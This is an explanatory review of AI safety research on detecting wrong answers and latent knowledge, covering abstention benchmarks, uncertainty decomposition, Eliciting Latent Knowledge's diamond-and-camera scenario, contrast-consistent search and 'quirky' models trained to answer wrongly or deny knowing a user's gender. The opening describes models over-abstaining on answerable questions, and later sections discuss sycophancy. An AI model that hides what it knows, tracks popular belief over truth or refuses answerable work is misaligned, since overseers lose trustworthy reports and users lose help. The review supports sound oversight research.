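Some models released in 2026 abstain too much. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models about changes in land use, which they investigate using satellite images and other tools. Twelve of its questions lack enough evidence for an answer. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts at these questions, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of attempts at answerable questions that required recognising something in an image, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these answerable questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

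A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model can tell which questions to avoid. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested this with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. Eight models answered each question twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. They could abstain both times. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, at 11 points.

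ChatGPT Astra also had the 63% rate, which the benchmark counts as "false abstention". But a model may not be able to answer these questions even though an expert can, and a model that does not know the answer is right to abstain. When ChatGPT Astra did choose an answer, it was right more often than any other model, so some of its abstentions were probably justified. *AbstentionBench* has the same limitation. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, with no class for answerable questions that the model cannot answer.

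Some models still had trouble with false premises in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 objected to only about 45% of 100 plausible-sounding but senseless questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code would affect customer retention.

### Why "unknown" is a label that expires

A "should abstain" label can be right when researchers build a dataset and wrong a year later, because a future event has since happened or an open problem has been solved. For example, the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof.

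After that, the benchmark penalises the better model. Suppose 100 problems are labelled "unsolved" and a model has correct solutions to ten. If it states those ten plainly and abstains on the other 90, its recall is 0.90, while a model that has solved none and abstains on all 100 gets 1.00. *AbstentionBench* has no reference answers for these questions, so its scoring cannot distinguish the ten solutions from hallucinations.

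Some labels become outdated within months. FreshQA, one of the 20 datasets, contains questions about current affairs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its October and December 2024 versions and marked a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed in between. Their models were trained on text from before the change, so they could not have known the new answer, but a model trained on text from 2025 could.

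This makes results for newer models hard to interpret. *TIAR* (2026) reports that on FreshQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of the questions marked "should abstain" and GPT-5.2 on 36%. If those labels date from 2024, GPT-5.2 may have been overconfident or may have known the new answers, and this recall figure does not show which.

Adding a date to each label would show which ones need rechecking, but a single label still would not fit every model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for classifying questions by type, when the useful distinction is why a particular model cannot answer them.

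### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several right answers, a model's sampled answers can differ even if it knows all of them. Researchers call this variation aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can tell the two apart.

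The researchers estimated a "true" probability for each right answer from how often English Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. A program counted passages containing both a candidate answer and keywords from the question, and a language model checked that each passage stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers added such probabilities to two existing datasets to make MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions).

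If $p^*_i$ is the true probability of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i\ln p_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i\ln p^*_i}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i\ln\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

When a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Entropy is then a useful guide to the epistemic uncertainty. If entropy is high, the model has spread its probability over many answers, so the right answer cannot have much of it. If entropy is low, one answer has nearly all the probability, and when the model is usually right, that answer is usually the right one.

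On the *Frozen* question, entropy can rank two models in the wrong order. A model that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 matches the true distribution, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0, but its entropy is 0.63. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89, but its entropy is only 0.06. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula using only the model's answer probabilities can avoid this problem, because the same probabilities can be exactly right for one question and badly wrong for another.

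Disagreement between different models has the same weakness. The researchers measured it as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose we ask three models to name one part of the fire triangle, and one is certain the answer is heat, another fuel and the third oxygen. Their disagreement is as large as it can be, yet their average prediction is almost exactly the true distribution.

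The table shows how well detectors ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, using a score that can be interpreted like an AUROC. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
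| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The drop in performance is real, but most users care about whether an answer is wrong, which this test does not measure. A model that always replies "Elsa" has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition, even though its answer is right every time. The Wikipedia counts also measure how often people mention an answer rather than how good it is. A detector could therefore do badly on this test and still be useful for finding wrong answers.

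Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used the more practical target in *Why Don't You Know?* and accepted any valid answer as right. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer. Methods that combine agreement with token probabilities did best on single-answer questions. With several valid answers, token probabilities alone could do better, because agreement methods count two different right answers as a conflict. On the vague questions, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered confidently instead of asking what the user meant. No method was best on every kind of question, so a developer would have to know which kind users will ask before choosing a detector.

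### Using a larger model as the reference

Another way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to ask whether a better model would still be uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this for single tokens in ordinary text. For example, the next word is knowable after "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of", but "Sweden has beautiful" could be followed by "lakes", "cities" or many other words.

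They took tokens on which a small model, such as LLaMA 7B, had high entropy and measured a larger model's entropy on the same tokens. If the larger model's entropy was near zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states. To stop the probes from relying on the small model's entropy, they trained each one on tokens for which that entropy was similar. Probes trained on Wikipedia were almost perfect on other Wikipedia text and also worked well on computer code, foreign-language text and forum posts. These probes transferred much better than most correctness probes, but they predict whether a larger model would have low entropy, not whether an answer is true.

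The labels depend on what the larger model has learned. If it hasn't learned a fact either, that fact gets the same label as a free choice of words. An undiscovered proof would get that label, so these labels also become outdated when a better model is released.

The strongest model available has no better model to supply labels, so Ahdritz and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need one. They put a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", before the unfinished one and measured how readily the model copied it. If the model has learned that there is only one right answer, but not which, it should copy more readily than if many endings are acceptable. With LLaMA models, this method separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for entropy. It failed with Pythia models, which tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt. Tomov and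 colleagues tested a related method that also measures how a model responds to answers placed in its prompt. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*.

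## What does a detector learn from people who may not know the answer?

Since nobody can label answers to questions that people cannot answer, a developer can train a detector on questions people can answer and hope that it works on the rest. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The labels record what people judged to be true. On easy questions those judgments are nearly always correct, so the training data may not show whether the detector should predict what is true or what people would judge to be true.

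### Two rules that agree in training

A truth rule for scoring statements gives a low risk score to those that are true, while a judgement rule gives a low risk score to those that a well-informed person would call true.

| Statement | In fact | Well-informed person's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats are mammals | true | true |
| 22 + 59 = 237 | false | false |
| Old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows | false | often "true" |
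| A long proof with one very subtle error is sound | false | perhaps "true" |

The claim about glass is a misconception that many educated people believe. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements, 20 of which are misconceptions that the labellers share, and each rule gives its own verdict a probability of 0.99. The judgement rule matches every label, so its average loss (the logistic loss used to train a probe) is 0.01. The truth rule contradicts 20 labels, with a loss of 4.6 on each, which raises its average to 0.10. Training therefore favours the judgement rule. If the developer finds and removes the 20 misconceptions, both rules have an average loss of 0.01 and fit the labels equally well.

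Which rule a detector learns matters on harder questions. A detector that has learned the judgement rule will rank answers at chance when people can only guess. If people share a misconception, it will give the popular falsehood a lower risk than the truth.

### The diamond in the vault

This argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI safety report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage, the system must in some sense represent the fact that the diamond is gone.

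The developers therefore add a second output, the "reporter", which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. The reporter could learn either of two methods. A "direct translator" finds the system's internal representation of the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. Both give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss, and any mistake by a labeller favours the human simulator. If a thief later steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the footage still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

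Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one believable way it could fail. They do not predict that training will produce the human simulator, and they call it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

Better labels help up to a point. In one proposal, a person tampers with the camera, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene. Detector developers could similarly ask experts to write wrong answers that ordinary labellers would accept. These labels penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best human reasoning. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the system might still contain information that even assisted people lack. Each improvement reduces the number of questions on which the two reporters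 disagree, though perhaps not to zero.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct, then has to judge code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, any system that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the engineer.

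The second theorem assumes that training does not favour any system over others that perform equally well. Because real training does favour some, such as those with small weights, the theorem doesn't show which rule a real detector would learn. It also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals.

### Does a detector have to learn either rule?

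A real detector can learn many rules besides tracking truth or imitating people. One of the probes described earlier learned mostly to measure answer length, and another detector did no better than chance when researchers negated the sentences. These other possible rules make it less likely that a detector has learned either truth or imitation. Most of the known failures involve ordinary features such as length and task type, and they occur on questions people can answer, so a developer is likely to meet those problems first.

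A linear probe is also more limited than the imagined reporter. It only computes a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state, so it cannot work out what a person would conclude. It can follow the judgement rule only if the model has already computed something close to a human verdict. Models probably compute this, because representing who believes what helps to predict human writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence. Its probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to its probe for truth, which suggests the model represents the two separately. However, nearly orthogonal probes can still share a signal, and the paper warns that its truth probe may measure how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

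### When would simplicity favour the truth?

Christiano and colleagues considered whether a preference for simple reporters would lead to the direct translator. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the system's concepts to human ones. If the system is small, the dictionary is probably simpler. But the dictionary grows as the system becomes more complex, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the system represents the world as atoms, for example, the dictionary has to define "how many people are in the room" in terms of atoms. For a complex enough system, the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

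They thought a penalty on computing time was more promising. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage. This advantage disappears if the training questions require only easy human reasoning. They left open whether a well-chosen set of questions could preserve it.

These comparisons matter less for a linear probe. If the model has already computed both truth and human judgement, the probe needs only one direction to read either. Which one it learns then depends on how strongly the hidden states represent each.

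Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is 3 for statements people would accept and −3 for those they would reject. In the training data the two always agree, so the hidden states are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A logistic regression probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights has weights proportional to (1, 3). With weights of exactly 1 and 3, a true statement that people accept scores 1 + 9 = 10. A true statement that people reject, with hidden state (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe labels it false, as people would. If the truth entry were ±3 and the acceptance entry ±1, the weights would swap too, and the same statement would score 9 − 1 = 8 and be labeled true.

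The probe has learned a mixture of the two rules, and the larger feature determines its answer on disputed statements. Which feature is larger in a real model depends on the model, the layer and the prompt, so we cannot predict from simplicity alone which rule the probe will follow.

### Detectors that measure the model's uncertainty

Many detectors are not designed to predict whether an answer is true. Labellers' mistakes cannot directly affect semantic entropy, for example, or the probes trained to predict it. But the language model was trained on human writing and may have learned the same mistakes from it.

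The table shows how four kinds of detector would ideally score the wrong answer that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. The "Belief" detector compares the answer with what the model has learned.

| State of the model | Truth | Belief | Human judgement | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has learned the misconception | high risk | low | low | low |
| Is unsure, so its samples vary | high risk | medium | low | high |
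| Has learned the right answer but always repeats the popular one | high risk | high | low | low |

Measuring uncertainty avoids the labellers' error only when the model is unsure. In the last row, which is the case that worried Christiano and colleagues, semantic entropy and the judgement rule both fail.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the model's beliefs. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a system's honest answers are always true once it is capable enough and has enough information. A good detector of dishonest answers would then catch every wrong answer. With weaker models, it would miss errors the model believes, such as the misconception in the first row.

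### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels cause the problem, a developer can try to find truth without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's hidden state for each. One obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

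$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both texts, the loss would be 0.25. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 here.

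Swapping the two probabilities also gives a loss of 0.05, but the final probability becomes 0.15 and the answer changes to "No". The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and reported the more accurate one. Measuring accuracy requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states seem to have contained better answers than its output, although the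 researchers note that the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop instead of the false answers, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

### Many features pass the same test

Human judgement is mostly consistent too. Someone who believes that glass flows will also reject the claim that it does not. So even if CCS works as intended, nothing in the method favours truth over popular belief.

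Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can have a perfect loss even if its answers depend only on an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and consider a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero as well.

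The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion after each review. The researchers had chosen her opinions at random. CCS and two other label-free methods found a direction that predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

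The researchers point out that the probe might instead have detected only whether the word at the end of each pair, "positive" or "negative", matched the one in Alice's opinion. Either way, it had not found the right answer.

A subtler version of the experiment gave weaker results. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her opinion on the text itself. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer. The other two methods still did well, and so did all three on T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model trained to follow instructions. So a detector can learn a character's opinion instead of the truth, but it does not always do so. Both experiments also put the competing opinion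 in the prompt, which probably makes it more prominent than a belief that labellers happen to share.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also consider a reply from Burns that only a few features in a model should behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. They expect the list to be long, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They add that even a short list would be hard to choose from, because there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

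### What consistency can still contribute

Consistency can at least rule out some probes, since a probe that accepts both a statement and its negation is not measuring truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses this check to evaluate CCS probes after training, not to improve them. A probe that tracks popular belief would also pass, so passing is only weak evidence that a probe measures truth.

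*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) offers a way to detect when a dataset contains several candidate features. It showed that the second term of the CCS loss, besides preventing answers of 0.5, pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. The paper replaced the loss with a calculation that returns a list of directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) for how consistently the two texts in a pair differ along it. One eigenvalue that stands out suggests a single consistent feature, while several large ones suggest several candidates.

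They tested this on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, with Llama-2-7B. CCS averaged 59% accuracy, but its results varied between random starts. Two directions stood out in the new calculation. The first measured whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a similar problem in small models. When the data mixed affirmative and negated statements, the main direction found without labels had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the negation direction and 0.157 with the truth direction.

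A developer could use a few easy labelled questions to choose from such a list, which takes far fewer labels than training a probe from scratch. These labels would have ruled out pleasantness on COPA, but they would not separate truth from human judgement, because both fit the easy labels equally well. In tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, combining easy labels with consistency helped only sometimes.

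Comparing answers across related cases gives a stronger check. Christiano and colleagues suggest using two nearly identical scenes, only one of which has obvious tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably imitating people. But a reporter could also learn to look consistent on every check people can apply. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions, includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look the same on camera. A human simulator would fail this test because it uses only the footage. However, a reporter could also pass by responding to an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

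*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains the model on verdicts from evaluators of varying quality, with an indication of how good each evaluator is. In use, the model is asked for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. It could learn that better evaluators make fewer mistakes, and so make fewer than the best of them. But if every training label comes from people, no example shows the ideal evaluator disagreeing with the best human one, and the model could learn to treat them as the same.

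## What do experiments that imitate such questions show?

Nobody can grade a detector on questions with no known answer, so researchers imitate such questions. They take questions with known answers, hide the answers while they build the detector, and then use the answers to grade it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers start with a pretrained language model, a "hard set" of unlabelled examples from the target task, and an "easy set" of labelled examples from a much simpler task. Easy-to-hard methods train on the easy set. Unsupervised elicitation methods, which try to get a model's best judgement of what is true without any correctness labels, use only the hard set. Researchers often train another detector on the hard set's hidden labels to show the best score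 a method could have reached.

### What makes a stand-in fair?

Such a test tells us more when the hidden questions closely resemble ones that people cannot answer. The model should have more information about the hidden questions than the people who supply the labels, or a detector will have little to find. But the answers should not appear in the model's training text, because recalling an answer is easier than working out a new one. The data should also contain the same distractions as the real task. Researchers must not use the hidden labels to make any choice, including which layer to use and when to stop training.

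People's judgement should also differ from the truth on the hidden questions. Otherwise, the test cannot distinguish a detector that has learned the truth from one that has learned people's judgement. This is hard to arrange because answer keys, such as those for college exams, record what experts believe.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted four question-answering datasets by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. One of their methods put eight to ten solved questions in the prompt. Another trained a linear probe on 160 questions to score each answer option from the model's hidden state. They measured success as the "supervision gap recovered":

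$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training. If a model gets 50% right with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gap.

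When Llama-2-70B's prompt included solved questions, the figure was between 70% and 100% for all six human measures of difficulty. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, probes trained on easy questions even did better than probes trained on hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues found that the benefit shrank at the largest difference in difficulty they tested. On college questions, training on 8th-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, while training on 3rd-grade science recovered 57%. They warned that their results might not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, "like unsolved scientific questions". They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

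In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much weaker generalisation. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, and fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap between training and test levels grew, and it sometimes left a model worse than it was without training.

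The two studies define "hard" differently, so the later result does not overturn the earlier one. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scores correlated weakly with most human measures of difficulty. On MATH, for example, their correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. A human overseer needs help with questions that are hard for people, and some of those may be easy for the model. If many of the hard questions in Hase and colleagues' 2024 study were like this, that would help explain why training on easy questions worked so well. This could be only part of the explanation, because their models' accuracy fell as questions got harder for people.

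### Judging solutions to harder problems

Both of those studies mostly tested whether models could answer harder questions. A detector only has to judge an answer, which may be easier. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of judging on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained evaluators to score solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at every level.

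To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote, giving more weight to solutions with better scores. This weighted vote beat a plain majority vote, and its advantage was larger on the harder levels. With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on 500 test problems of all levels. A plain majority vote among 256 samples from a model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, reached 46.0% at best.

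Results in programming were similar. When an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. On 100 competition-level problems, the number solved rose from zero to three.

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model, but this evidence is weaker. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0% overall, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, a gain of about three problems. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems influenced the result.

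The voting results are good evidence that a learned evaluator can remain useful on harder problems of the same kind. But a valid step of algebra is valid at any level, so training on easier problems teaches the evaluator much of what it needs for harder ones. Such training may not help as much with judging claims in an unfamiliar science.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In the story of the diamond and the camera, Christiano and colleagues worried about a model that represents the truth while its answers follow something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built small "quirky" models that behave this way. They fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic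 error when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so under Bob's name the model should accept 22 + 59 = 91 and reject 81.

The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, all under Alice's name, and applied them to the hardest quarter under Bob's. A probe that detects the right answer and one that predicts the model's output look the same in training under Alice's name, but they give different results under Bob's.

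Most probes followed the right answer. The best had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels under Alice's name scored 0.87, so the best probe closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it closed 89%. Across datasets, results ranged from 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere to 40% on science exam questions.

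Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on easy questions, which requires no labels for hard questions.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a probe that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. CCS is attractive because it can also train on unlabelled hard questions, but it recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the data, including Bob's hard questions. With the same change in training data, a related label-free method fell from 54% to 36%.

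The researchers also tried to flag Bob's cases without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new example departed from that pattern. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These models are a favourable case for probes, because the fine-tuning that taught them the errors also taught them the right answers under another name. A model that has absorbed a misconception from its training text may not contain the right answer at all. The experiment shows that a probe can find a right answer that the model does not give, but it does not measure how often models contain one.

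A later set of test models hides a fact instead of an answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The best techniques across their tests supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without using hidden states.

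### Letting a model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that does better than CCS on standard benchmarks. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for a set of true/false labels $y_i$ for the examples $x_i$ that maximises

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-I$$

The sum is high when the language model can predict each label from the others. If the labels mark correct equations as true and incorrect ones as false, a model that has learned arithmetic can use that pattern to predict the next label, but it cannot do this if the labels are random. The second term, $I$, counts contradictions, such as marking both "5 + 2 = 7" and "5 + 2 = 8" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

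Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step. It typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely based on the other examples' labels, and repairs any contradictions. If $U$ rises, it keeps the change. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then use the finished labels to train or prompt the model.

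The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters (GSM8K) and 70 billion (the other two tasks).

| Task | ICM labels | True labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The blog task is the closest of the three to a question that people cannot answer. Five annotators were right on only 60% of 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The bloggers stated their own gender, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's judgement of the text. A model that imitated the annotators could not reach 80%.

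But the method may have contributed little to this result. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked the same model directly, with no examples, and got about 75%. Wen and colleagues had got about 65%, and a small difference in the prompt may explain the gap. With true labels in the prompt, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 78%, which leaves only about three points for any method to gain. When they ran ICM on this task with the original settings, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. The annotators' accuracy was also close to chance, so the task does not test what happens when people are confidently wrong.

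TruthfulQA could test that, since its questions invite common misconceptions. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that, on this dataset, the rule against contradictions used the hidden labels. It required the method to give two answers to the same question the same label exactly when their true labels matched. Suppose a question has three false answers, one obviously false. Once the method marks that one as false, the rule forces it to mark the other two as false, even if the model would have accepted them. The leak probably does not explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was only moderately lower without the rule.

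Much simpler methods did nearly as well on these benchmarks. Shrivastava and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt, which closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so they must help mainly by showing the model what the task is. Reusing the model's own predictions as the next round's examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83% to 100% of it. The researchers conclude that matching true labels on these datasets is not very difficult.

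Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected their method to fail. Without telling the model, they counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches the compatible conclusion that a model can improve by making its answers more coherent if it already closely approximates the process that produced the data. Otherwise, it may become more coherent about the wrong thing.

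### Distracting features

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature in the data, the training sets had about as many true examples as false ones, and every question had a definite answer. They removed these advantages one at a time. They tested prompting methods, CCS, probes along the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" hidden states differ most, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

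In the first set of experiments, the model saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and had to judge which was more correct. The researchers then added a distraction that favoured one solution at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers (the sycophancy cue), most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of its verbs changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent to the model.

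Some of the drop in the sycophancy experiment may also come from the model reasonably relying on misleading evidence. A professor's answer is usually good evidence, and the model had no indication that this professor was right only half the time.

That explanation does not apply to LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had labels for its accuracy and its political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know many of the facts, but ignorance alone would make its answers random and so would not explain the match with political leaning. The easy-to-hard probe also failed. Its training labels ruled out many wrong features but could not rule out political leaning,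 because the training statements were about numbers and had no political leaning.

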